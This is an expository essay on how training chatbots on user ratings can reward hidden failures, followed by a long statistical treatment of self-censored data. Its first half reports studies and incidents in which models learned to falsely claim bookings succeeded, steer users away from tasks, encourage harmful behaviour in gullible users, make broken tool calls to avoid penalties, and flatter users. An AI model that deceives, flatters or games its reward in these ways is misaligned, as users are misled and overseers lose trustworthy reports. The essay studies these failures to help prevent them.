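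Developers can use user ratings to train a chatbot in two ways. They can train directly on the rated answers, making those with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Since users rate so few answers, developers may instead train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating an answer would get, and use it to score answers that nobody has rated. Both methods reward the chatbot for pleasing the user, whether or not it completed the task.

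### A failed booking

Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and fails. (The numbers here are invented.) If it admits this, the user gives a thumbs-down, which counts as −1. If it claims success, 90% of users don't notice the failure before they rate the answer, and they give a thumbs-up, or +1. The other 10% notice and give −1. The average score for concealing the failure is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

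Concealment scores 1.8 points higher than honesty, although no user has a ticket. Nobody has withheld a rating so far, but the ratings are misleading because most users gave them before they knew what had happened.

Now suppose that half of the users who notice a failure leave without rating. If the developer drops unrated conversations, 95 out of every 100 remain, with 90 positive ratings and 5 negative ones. The average rises to 85 ÷ 95, or about 0.89. If all the users who noticed a failure left without rating, the average would be 1.

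The developer could instead keep the silent users and score them as zero, which gives 85 ÷ 100 = 0.85. But the developer has to apply the same rule when the chatbot is honest. The table below assumes that half of the users who hear an honest admission also leave without rating.

| | Average for concealing | Average for admitting | Advantage of concealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates | 0.80 | −1.00 | 1.80 |
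| Half of those who know of the failure are silent, and the developer drops them | 0.89 | −1.00 | 1.89 |
| The same users are silent, and the developer scores them as zero | 0.85 | −0.50 | 1.35 |

Scoring a missing rating as zero looks better here because it halves the penalty for honesty, but it also rewards evasion. A chatbot that gets no rating because it changes the subject to hotels earns 0, while an honest one earns −0.5.

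Neither rule makes honesty pay. Let d be the share of users who notice a concealed failure, a the probability that a user who believes the booking worked gives a rating, and b the probability that a user who knows it failed does. The advantage of concealing is then

- 2(1 − d)a ÷ [(1 − d)a + db] if the developer drops silent users, and
- (1 − d)(a + b) if the developer scores them as zero.

Both are positive as long as some users who miss the failure give a rating, even when most ratings are complaints. If 30% of users who know of a failure respond but only 1% of satisfied users do, dropping those who don't respond gives concealment an average rating of −0.54, which is still higher than −1.

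Training on user ratings could favor honesty if enough users rewarded it. If a share g of users give an admission of failure a thumbs-up (+1) and the rest a thumbs-down (−1), its average rating is 2g − 1. When everyone rates, this exceeds the average for concealing the failure only if g + d is more than 1, where d is the share of users who notice a concealed failure. If 10% notice, more than 90% would have to give the admission a thumbs-up.

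Real users may notice even less at the time. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, *Who's in Charge?* found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in only 0.048% and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, partly because people who regret following the model's advice may never return to the chat to say so.

### When raters see only part of the work

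Concealment is one case of a more general problem, which Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically. In their model, a person sees only part of what an AI system did and forms a belief about the rest. The person then tends to prefer whichever piece of work has the higher expected value under that belief. Training on these preferences maximises how good the work looks, which Lang and colleagues write as G_obs, rather than its true value, G. They define the overestimation error as

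max(0, G_obs − G).

If a failed booking is really worth −1 but looks worth 0.8 on average, the overestimation error is 1.8.

Their main theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. If the behaviour that looks best is not actually the best, then compared with the best behaviour, it either makes results look better than they are ("deceptive inflation"), gives up some real value to make a good impression ("overjustification"), or does both. In one example, an assistant installing software can send error messages where the user never sees them. If the user takes a clean screen as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors. In another, the assistant clutters the screen with overly detailed logs.

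The gap between appearance and value would disappear if raters knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly. A traveller who knew how often the chatbot lied would discount its claims of success. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. They also consider a developer who knows what raters believe about the behaviour they can't see. The developer can sometimes work out the raters' true preferences. In other cases, several sets of preferences fit the ratings equally well, no matter how many ratings there are.

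### An experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a language model learns from ratings like these. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the model on the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

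In one task, the model had to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error, and within a few rounds the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. It also learned to act as if it had never tried to book, or to talk the user out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

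In another task, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drug use or violent urges. Most rated sensible advice highly, but some gave high ratings to responses that encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others proper advice. It identified them from profiles that described them as gullible. When the two groups were equal in size, the model could tell them apart by a difference in favourite colour.

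A developer would struggle to find such behaviour by sampling, because a random 100 conversations would include only about two with vulnerable users. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect it either. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on them as before training.

The researchers then tried two safeguards. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training. In the therapy task, this improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the data. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

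The second safeguard used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced harm. In the booking task, it stopped the model being trained from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at detecting. In the therapy task, the filter detected most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

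The experiment involved no real users, and real booking tools do not fail every time. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers would be enough, since 2% was enough in the simulation. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are also far weaker than current models. They cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

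The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit what raters cannot see. It does not measure how much worse this becomes when users notice a failure but don't report it, because the unrated conversations were the 14 out of 16 with middling scores, whether or not the user had noticed anything wrong.

### How companies have treated silence

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people can add to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages get a heart. The researchers labelled these messages 1 and all others 0, and the model learned to predict the probability of a heart. They combined its scores with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

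In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Its tone became bubblier, and too much of this training could make a model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", possibly because users often add a heart as they end a conversation.

Labelling a missing reaction as 0 keeps dissatisfied users in the data but gives them the same label as satisfied users who didn't react. The reward model therefore can't learn to distinguish a serious error from an ordinary good answer that got no heart. It also penalised some proper refusals, because users rarely give them hearts. Filtering out these examples barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

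Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts. Han and colleagues conclude that the score can help decide which versions to release, alongside other checks. But a score that predicts hearts well does not necessarily predict failures that users overlook.

Cursor originally discarded any example in which its coding model, Composer, made a broken tool call, so those calls went unpenalized. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor solved this by counting broken calls as failures.

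Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. This resembles the chatbot that changes the subject to hotels. Cursor's monitoring showed that the model was making fewer edits, so the company changed the reward.

The broken calls are direct evidence from a commercial product that leaving failures out of training can change a model's behaviour. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulations, because users trying to get work done will object. Their argument applies to failures users notice quickly. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, too early to reflect a bug that appears a month later.

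A developer can also ignore praise and learn only from corrections. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split each follow-up message into requirements for any correct answer, optional preferences, and unusable content. Only the requirements change the trained model's default behaviour. In the booking example, a deceived user's "thanks" would have no effect, while "you never booked it" could teach the model to check. If users who noticed the failure stayed silent, the model would have fewer corrections to learn from, but it would not be rewarded for the lie. These predictions are based on the method's design, not on a test with concealed failures.

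Developers can also reweight ratings to account for who gives them, or have another AI system judge the unrated answers, but both approaches require their own assumptions.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

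The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also notes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". The ratings may not have been the main cause, since OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not estimate the effect of each change.

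Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users. It measured their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how they used the product, and the results looked good. But if training on ratings makes a model too agreeable, the model is likely to pass a test based partly on ratings. Testing a risk model on the records used to train it has the same weakness. OpenAI's other evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree.

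OpenAI released the model because users seemed to like it, although some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. OpenAI states that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. The Decoder also reports that users came back to the model more often.

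OpenAI reported that user feedback and other signals had made the model's sycophancy clear within two days of the full release, so its account does not show that dissatisfied users kept quiet. Sycophancy this obvious drew complaints quickly once many people had the model, but a chatbot that flattered only a small group might not have.

### Deleting feedback at random

In *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a model can still learn when feedback is missing. They gave small, recent models a series of office and research tasks. A simulated user with a hidden list of criteria returned one score and one comment per task. In their method, the model then made seven more attempts at each task in a copy of the workspace. A frozen copy of the original model scored these attempts against criteria it had written with the help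 of the user's feedback.

In one test, researchers withheld the feedback on a random half of 320 research tasks, so the frozen copy wrote its criteria for those tasks from the task description alone. The trained model still scored substantially above its starting score of 21.3 out of 100.

A method that withstands random deletion can still be misled when complaints are withheld. Random deletion is a mild test because the data are missing completely at random. In the booking example, deleting half of all ratings at random leaves 45 positive and 5 negative ratings from the 100 users, and the average is still 0.8. Deleting 5 of the 10 complaints and no other ratings raises the average to 0.89.

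The method also depended little on feedback. After the full series of 1,800 research tasks, the model scored 41.2 with feedback and 37.4 with criteria based only on the task, so about four fifths of the improvement did not need the user's feedback. In a harsher test, the simulated user gave misleading comments on 80% of tasks, though its numerical scores were unchanged. After 20 training steps, the model scored 29.0, compared with 28.2 without feedback.

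The researchers could easily run a more relevant test by having the simulated user withhold feedback mainly after poor results, since it has information on how well each task went. To imitate concealed failures as well, they would need to hide some of the work from it.

Tan and colleagues did encounter disguised failures. Some outputs had a Word document's file extension but contained only plain text, and the simulated user could give them partial credit because the text looked plausible. The models exploited this more as training continued, so the researchers gave every missing or malformed file a score of zero. Like Cursor's fix, this counts a broken result as a failure instead of leaving it out.

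The method Tan and colleagues use still drops attempts that the frozen copy fails to score. A model that learned to cause scoring errors on its worst attempts could avoid the penalty, as Composer did, though Tan and colleagues do not report this happening.

### Retraining again and again

A company that retrains on its users' ratings collects each new batch of data from the model it has just changed. Suppose all 560 failures in the running example are failed bookings, and the model at first conceals 1% of them. As before, half of the users who know of a failure stay silent, and the developer drops them from the data. Concealing a failure then scores 1.89 points more than admitting it.

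How fast concealment spreads depends on the training method. One common method maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. If the developer measures the distance from the previous version with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard choice, and weights the reward and the penalty equally, the best solution multiplies the odds of concealment by e^1.89, or about 6.7, in every round.

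| Rounds of retraining | Failures in 10,000 uses | Share concealed | Thumbs-down ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 560 | 1% | 277 |
| 1 | 560 | 6% | 264 |
| 2 | 560 | 31% | 202 |
| 3 | 560 | 75% | 91 |
| 4 | 560 | 95% | 40 |

After four rounds, negative ratings have fallen by 86%, but the model fails exactly as often as before. At Cursor's pace, four rounds could take less than a day, though a real update would probably change the model less.

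If every user in this example gave a rating, the model would still conceal 93% of failures after four rounds, so users' silence is not the main reason that concealment spreads. But the developer would receive 91 negative ratings instead of 40 and would be more likely to notice the problem.

Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that harmful behaviour can grow over repeated rounds of training. Jackson and colleagues documented a model exploiting dropped records in a product that Cursor retrains often, though the company found and fixed the problem. Neither study varied how often people who noticed a failure reported it, so the claim that underreporting makes matters worse from round to round is an inference from calculations like the one above.

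The share of users who notice could also change between rounds. If people who catch the chatbot lying stop using it, those who remain will be less likely to notice. If the share fell from 10% to 5%, the average score for concealing would rise from 0.8 to 0.9, even if everyone gave a rating. But travellers who have arrived at an airport without a ticket may start to check their bookings before they rate the chatbot, which would lower the score for concealing.

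## What the recorded data can and cannot reveal

If operators leave failures out of the records because they are failures, a developer cannot find the true failure rate by collecting more records or analysing them with a better method.

In the running example, the records of hard uses contain 1,600 successes and 40 failures. Suppose the developer knows that operators record every success, but does not know how many hard uses there were or what share of the failures they report. Any of the reporting rates in this table would produce the same records.

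| Reporting rate for failures | Failures that happened | Hard uses in total | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 1,640 | 2.4% |
| 50% | 80 | 1,680 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 400 | 2,000 | 20% |

More records of the same kind would not show which of the three rates is correct. With a hundred times as many uses, the file would contain 160,000 successes and 4,000 failures, and all three rates would still fit. Statisticians call such a rate "not identified", meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine its value.

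Mohan and Pearl prove that analysts cannot recover the true distribution of a self-censored variable, one whose value affects whether it is reported, without information beyond the recorded data. In their example, very rich and very poor people are reluctant to state their income in a survey. No method can recover the true distribution of incomes from the answers alone, however many people respond and however the analyst fills in the missing answers.

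Assuming that the data follow particular formulas does not always narrow the possibilities to one answer. In *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015) point to cases in which several answers fit the data even though the outcome follows a bell curve and the chance of recording it follows a logistic curve.

The developer also cannot confirm from the file that outcomes are missing at random. Mohan and Pearl show that if only the outcome is ever missing, any data are compatible with that claim. If a second item also has gaps, the developer can sometimes refute the claim. Suppose some records of hard uses lack the outcome and others lack the repair cost. If the known repair costs are higher where the outcome is blank than where it is recorded, the data are not missing at random. But a file that passes this test may still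 be self-censored.

### Bounds from a count of uses

A count of all uses narrows the range of possible failure rates. If a counter in the product shows 2,000 hard uses, 360 are missing from the records. The failure rate is 40 ÷ 2,000 = 2% if all 360 were successes, and 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20% if all were failures. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that these are called worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about the missing cases and so give the widest range that fits the data. The economist Charles Manski pioneered this approach, known as partial identification.

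The bounds are 18 percentage points apart, which is the share of uses missing from the records. If the developer also knows that operators record every success, as in the earlier calculation for all 10,000 uses, the failure rate must be exactly 20%. This result depends heavily on that assumption. If 100 of the missing uses were successes whose records were lost to a bad connection, the true failure rate would be 15%.

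For routine uses, the same calculation gives bounds of 1% and 2%, compared with 2% and 20% for hard uses. Hard uses are therefore at least as risky as routine ones, whatever happened in the missing cases, and could be up to 20 times as risky. A developer who wants a person to check every kind of use with a failure risk above 5% can already exempt routine uses, but can't yet tell whether hard uses need checking.

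Wide ranges like this have discouraged statisticians. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Cochran tried worst-case bounds for incomplete surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues for reporting bounds anyway, because people can agree on conclusions that need only weak assumptions. Manski uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact figures that rest on unsupported assumptions. A developer who reported a failure rate of 2.4% for hard uses would be assuming, without support, that operators record failures as reliably as successes.

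A developer can sometimes use bounds to choose between two models even when many outcomes are missing. Suppose the models disagree on 100 cases, and the developer knows the outcome of 70. If the new model was right in 60 of those and the old one in 10, the new model made fewer mistakes even if the old one was right in all 30 remaining cases.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study a harder version of this choice, in which an algorithm must be fair to two groups as well as accurate. They allow outcomes to be missing for any reason, and work out whether the current algorithm could be one of the best compromises for at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were. This result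 applies when accuracy means the share of correct classifications and fairness means giving both groups a positive decision at similar rates. They have to assume that outcomes are missing at random to find the full set of best compromises exactly. They are still working on applications to real data.

### How low would the reporting rate have to be?

A developer without a count of uses can try out different reporting rates and see where the decision changes. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. If operators record every success and a share r of the failures, the failure rate on hard uses is

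(40 ÷ r) ÷ (1,600 + 40 ÷ r) = 1 ÷ (1 + 40r).

The failure rate on hard uses reaches 5% when r, the share of failures that operators report, is 0.475, so a person should check these uses if operators report less than that. For routine uses, the failure rate would exceed 5% only if operators reported fewer than about 19% of failures. If operators also lose some successes, the same thresholds apply to the reporting rate for failures divided by the reporting rate for successes.

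The developer now only has to judge whether the reporting rate is above 47.5%, which is easier than guessing its exact value. The hospital comparisons described earlier found between 1.6% and 35% of the harmful events in the reporting systems. Operators of this system may be more diligent than hospital staff, but the difference would have to be considerable to make the checks unnecessary.

*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reports a sensitivity analysis for a German bank that observed repayment only for applicants it accepted. A model of repayment among accepted existing customers had nine statistically significant coefficients. Bücker then allowed applicants who would repay to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as those who would not, given the same recorded characteristics. Five of the nine estimates kept their sign, but after allowing for random error, only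 the coefficient for the lowest credit-bureau class did. Three of the nine were uncertain even before Bücker allowed for hidden selection, because the sensitivity analysis covered all existing customers who applied, and the data contain less information about those the bank rejected.

### Something that changes reporting but not failure

A developer can narrow the bounds with an instrument, something that affects whether operators report a failure but is unrelated to whether the system fails. Suppose the developer randomly assigns a one-click reporting form to half of the 2,000 hard uses and keeps a long form for the rest. Operators report 10% of failures on the long form and 50% on the one-click form.

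| | Long form | One-click form |
|---|---|---|
| Hard uses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Successes in the records | 800 | 800 |
| Failures in the records | 20 | 100 |
| Uses missing from the records | 180 | 100 |
| Possible failure rates | 2% to 20% | 10% to 20% |

Because chance decided who got which form, the true failure rate should be the same in both groups, apart from random variation. So it must lie where the two ranges overlap, between 10% and 20%. The developer doesn't know the exact rate, but does know that it is above 5% and that a person should check hard uses. This conclusion holds even if some successes are missing from the records.

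The developer can compare the two sets of records to verify that the form changes reporting. The assumption that the form does not change the failure rate is harder to verify. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but operators who expect more failures to be discovered might take more care.

The assumption would be much less plausible if sites had chosen their own forms, because sites that want better reporting may also work more safely. In the Dutch catheter study, hospitals with reporting built into the patient record registered a larger share of their complications. To use that difference as an instrument, an analyst with only the reports would have to assume that complications were equally common at both groups of hospitals.

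### A recorded sign of failure

A failure may leave a trace elsewhere even if the operator withholds the report. Miao and colleagues define a shadow variable as one that is related to the outcome but, among cases with the same outcome and the same other recorded features, is unrelated to whether the outcome is in the data. The analyst needs the shadow variable's value for every case, including those with missing outcomes.

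Suppose the product automatically logs restarts, even for uses that operators never write up. Restarts follow 60% of the recorded failures on hard uses, 5% of the recorded successes, and 16% of all 2,000 hard uses. If restarts are just as common after unrecorded failures and successes as after recorded ones, the true failure rate p satisfies

0.60 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p) = 0.16,

which gives p = 0.11 ÷ 0.55 = 20%. The developer gets the exact rate without knowing how many failures operators report. Mohan and Pearl use the same kind of calculation to recover a distribution of high and low incomes from data on work experience. Miao and colleagues cite a proof that a valid shadow variable always identifies the answer when both it and the outcome have only two possible values.

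In practice the estimate would be imprecise, because the 60% comes from only 40 recorded failures. Chance variation in that figure alone could put the failure rate between about 16% and 28%.

A bigger danger is that operators may be more likely to report failures that force a restart, since these are hard to ignore. Suppose restarts follow 60% of all failures but 90% of the reported ones. The calculation then gives 0.11 ÷ 0.85, or 13%, and no one could detect the error from the records.

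Miao and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which some teachers' assessments were missing, but every child had a report from a parent. The parent's report is a plausible shadow variable because it is probably related to the teacher's assessment but has little influence on whether a teacher with a given opinion responds. It would not be valid if worried parents pressed teachers to reply.

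*Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) proposes alcoholic hepatitis, a liver disease, as a shadow variable for drinking habits that some patients do not disclose. The proposal could fail if doctors question patients with the disease more persistently about alcohol.

### When no shadow variable is available

Bücker looked for a shadow variable among the 13 characteristics the German bank had recorded and found none. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote used the number of months an applicant had lived at their current address as a shadow variable, because it seemed to have no effect on acceptance. But it also had almost no connection with default, so it revealed very little about the rejected applicants. The analysis estimated that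 the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for good applicants than for bad ones, but Bücker's rough 95% range for this figure runs from 1.6 to about 630,000.

A much larger dataset did not solve the problem. Bücker examined 1.8 million applications to the US lender Lending Club from 2014 and found that all six available characteristics affected which loans received funding. The credit score was the best predictor of repayment, but it was about five times as strongly related to the funding decision as to repayment.

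Bücker proves that this happens whenever a lender selects applicants with a score designed to predict the outcome the analyst wants to study. Any characteristic that improves the score's predictions affects who is accepted, so it cannot be a shadow variable. A useful shadow variable could still exist if a characteristic predicts the outcome in a way the scoring model cannot represent. For example, very low and very high values might both be risky, while the model allows only a steady rise or fall. One could also exist if the analyst is studying a different outcome or population from the one used to build the score.

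AI developers could run into the same problem. If a developer keeps only the conversations that a triage model flags as likely failures, the signals that help the model flag them cannot serve as shadow variables.

Even a valid shadow variable may be too weak to help. In one of Bücker's simulations, a reliable 95% confidence set for how strongly missingness depended on the outcome had finite limits in 89% of runs with 8,000 cases when the shadow variable was strong. When the shadow variable's correlation with the relevant part of the outcome was only 0.05, the set had finite limits in 7% of runs.

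### Using a language model to read the transcripts

Chat transcripts may offer a new source of shadow variables. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) have a language model read every conversation, including those users did not rate, and judge how well the service went. The judgements do not have to be accurate, but among users with the same true rating, they must be unrelated to whether a user submits that rating. If the judgements are too coarse to identify the average rating exactly, the method gives bounds on it instead.

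The researchers tested this on 3,300 customer service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, all of which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. To decide which ratings to hide, they had language models imitate customers choosing whether to respond. Worst-case bounds on the average rating were 2.05 points apart. With the language model's judgements, the bounds were 0.23 points apart on average, and their midpoint was typically within 0.06 points of the true average.

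Asking the language model to imitate a particular customer gave wider bounds than asking it to act as a neutral auditor. Details about the customer can improve predictions of the rating, but they can also reveal how likely that person is to respond, which would violate the assumption. Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem had been solved worked best.

The researchers could check the assumption because the non-response was simulated, and they found only small violations. They could not check it with real missing ratings, and real customers may behave differently from language models.

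The assumption could also fail if the developer wants to know whether a task failed, rather than whether the user was satisfied. In the earlier example of a chatbot that lies about booking a flight, a language model reading the transcript would probably judge the booking a success, and the deceived user would have no reason to complain. The model would mostly recognise the same failures that users do, so its judgements would be related to whether users report a failure, even among failed bookings.

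Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong show how to widen the bounds to allow for a chosen degree of violation. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) likewise recommends a sensitivity analysis when a shadow variable only partly meets its conditions.

### Operators who differ in strictness

Differences in how strictly operators report failures can also serve as an instrument. If cases are assigned to operators at random, a failure that a lax operator leaves out could equally have gone to a strict one who would have reported it. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) work out what an analyst can learn from such differences between judges or loan officers, whose decisions determine which outcomes become known.

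They set three conditions. First, the decision-makers must differ in how often they let an outcome become known. Second, among cases with the same recorded features, the assignment of cases to decision-makers must be unrelated to the true outcome and to anything unrecorded that affects that outcome. Third, the decision-maker must affect the recorded outcome only by determining whether it is observed.

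Each operator's cases then give worst-case lower and upper bounds, and the true failure rate must lie between the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. The calculation is the same as for the two reporting forms. A single operator who reports nearly everything can narrow the range a great deal. For example, if one operator handled 1,000 randomly assigned hard uses and reported every success and 90% of the failures, the range would shrink to between 18% and 20%.

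These conditions are plausible where a court assigns bail cases to judges at random. They would fail if a company gave the hardest jobs to its most conscientious operators, who would then fail more often than everyone else. The US Army officers who spoke to Wong and Gerras also differed in strictness, and combat units took accidental weapon firings especially seriously. But combat soldiers may handle loaded weapons more often, so an analyst could not assume that such accidents were equally common in other units.

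The data sometimes show that operators did not handle comparable cases. If one operator's failure rate is bounded between 2% and 8% and another's between 10% and 20%, no single rate fits both. When the samples are large enough that random variation cannot plausibly explain the gap, the cases were not comparable. Overlapping bounds, however, do not prove that the cases were comparable.

To get an exact answer, Chen, Li and Mao must also assume that unrecorded facts that predict the outcome are unrelated to how much the decision-makers differ. This could hold if all loan officers gave the same weight to what they learned in an interview and differed only in their general leniency. The researchers consider the assumption too strong for many real situations.

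The formula for the exact answer clearly fails when operators hide failures, because operators then differ in how they treat failures but not successes. With two equally sized groups, the formula divides the difference in recorded failures by the difference in total recorded cases. For the two reporting forms, that gives (100 − 20) ÷ (900 − 820), a failure rate of 100%. The bounds of 10% and 20% remain correct.

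Bounds can be more useful than an exact formula even when the formula's assumption holds. Chen, Li and Mao took 10,459 home loans with known outcomes, simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers rejected. Classifiers trained to limit the worst-case error within the bounds were more accurate than those trained only on the visible outcomes, especially when the officers relied heavily on information missing from the data. They also outperformed classifiers based on the exact formula, including in simulations designed to satisfy its assumption. The researchers suggest the formula did worse because it divides one estimate by another, which makes its results unstable.

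## Statistical corrections and the assumptions they need

Statistical corrections combine the records with an assumption about how cases went missing. They can recover the true failure rate from badly skewed records if the assumption is right. But a wrong assumption can leave the corrected figure as misleading as the raw one, and the error often can't be detected from the records.

### Inverse probability weighting

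Inverse probability weighting counts each recorded case as one divided by its probability of being recorded. If operators report one in ten failures on hard uses, each reported failure stands for ten. The developer needs the records and a reporting rate for each kind of case, and then calculates

estimated failure rate = total weight of recorded failures ÷ total weight of all recorded cases.

Weighting each of the 40 recorded failures on hard uses by 10 gives 400 failures. Operators record every success, so the 1,600 successes keep a weight of 1, and the estimated failure rate is 400 ÷ 2,000 = 20%, which is correct.

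The estimate depends heavily on the assumed reporting rate. If the developer believes operators report 20% of these failures, the 40 reports count as 200 and the estimate falls to 200 ÷ 1,800, or 11%. The estimate is imprecise even when the assumed rate is right, because the weights also magnify chance variation in the number of reports. With 400 failures and a reporting rate of 10%, the number of reports will usually lie between 28 and 52, which puts the estimate between 15% and 25%.

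Weighting cannot recover a kind of failure that operators never report. Suppose 100 of the 400 failures are silent data errors that nobody notices, and all 40 reports concern crashes. Weights based on the overall reporting rate of 10% give the right total but count every failure as a crash. A model trained on the weighted records would overestimate the risk of crashes and learn nothing about data errors.

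Survey statisticians have used such weights since the 1950s. Schnabel and colleagues applied them to recommender systems, where people mostly rate what they expect to like. In one test, they filled the gaps in a table of film ratings, then hid about 95% of the entries, low ratings more often than high ones. They compared two deliberately flawed sets of predictions, with true average errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars. On the visible ratings alone, the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set looked better. With weighting, the estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026.

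In that test the researchers knew the probabilities, because they had hidden the ratings themselves. For real data they estimated them in two ways. One uses Bayes' rule:

P(recorded | outcome) = P(outcome | recorded) × P(recorded) ÷ P(outcome).

The last term has to come from a small random sample of cases. For failures on hard uses, the rule gives 2.4% × 82% ÷ 20% = 10%. A developer with such a sample can already estimate the failure rate, but can still use the weights to train a model on the full records.

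The other way is to use recorded features, such as a customer's age or whether the shop promoted an item, to predict how likely a rating is to appear. This doesn't require a random sample, but it assumes that, once those features are accounted for, the rating itself doesn't affect whether it appears.

Both methods improved predictions of real ratings. For songs on Yahoo, Schnabel and colleagues used Bayes' rule with about 2,700 ratings of randomly chosen songs, and the average squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99. For coats in a simulated online shop, they used recorded features, and the error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two datasets differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the random sample caused the larger improvement.

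In the running example, weights based on recorded features would barely help. A developer who knows the number of uses can see that the records contain 99% of the routine uses and 82% of the hard ones. Weighting by these figures raises the estimated failure rate from 1.26% to 1.30%, while the true rate is 5.6%. The weights restore the proper share of hard uses, but they give failures and successes on hard uses the same weight.

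### Doubly robust estimation

A developer can also fill in missing outcomes with predictions, which is called imputation. *Using machine learning to estimate the incidence rate of intimate partner violence* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) did this for a 2010 survey in China. It used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and estimated the rate of physical violence at 7.1%. If people who had suffered violence were more likely to leave the question blank than otherwise similar people, the model was trained on too few of them and the estimate is too low.

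Doubly robust estimation combines predictions with weights. The developer fits one model, m(X), that predicts the outcome from the recorded features, and another, e(X), that predicts the chance of the outcome being recorded. For every case, the calculation starts from the predicted outcome. Where the true outcome is known, it adds the prediction error, divided by e(X):

estimate = (1 ÷ n) × Σ [ m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) ÷ e(X) ].

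Here n is the total number of cases, and R is 1 if the outcome is in the data and 0 otherwise. When outcomes are missing at random, the estimate is right, apart from random variation, if either of the two models is right.

In the first section's example, operators keep half of the routine records and a tenth of the hard ones before they know the outcome. The developer has 4,000 routine records with 80 failures and 200 hard records with 40. Suppose a poor outcome model predicts the same 2.86% failure rate for every use, or 286 failures in 10,000 uses. The correction is (80 − 114.3) ÷ 0.5 = −69 for routine uses and (40 − 5.7) ÷ 0.1 = +343 for hard ones, which brings the total to 560, the true number.

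If the outcome model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors cancel within each kind of use and the estimate is again 560. If both models ignore the kind of use, the estimate stays at 286.

This double protection doesn't help when operators hide failures because they are failures. In the running example, the developer could fit both models perfectly to the records and still get 1.3%, because neither model allows the outcome to affect reporting. Miao and colleagues developed a doubly robust method for data missing not at random, but it needs a valid shadow variable.

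Dividing by e(X) also causes problems when some cases have almost no chance of being recorded, because the few that are recorded get enormous weights. Chang and Wiens point out that this can happen when doctors follow a sharp rule, such as testing only patients with certain symptoms.

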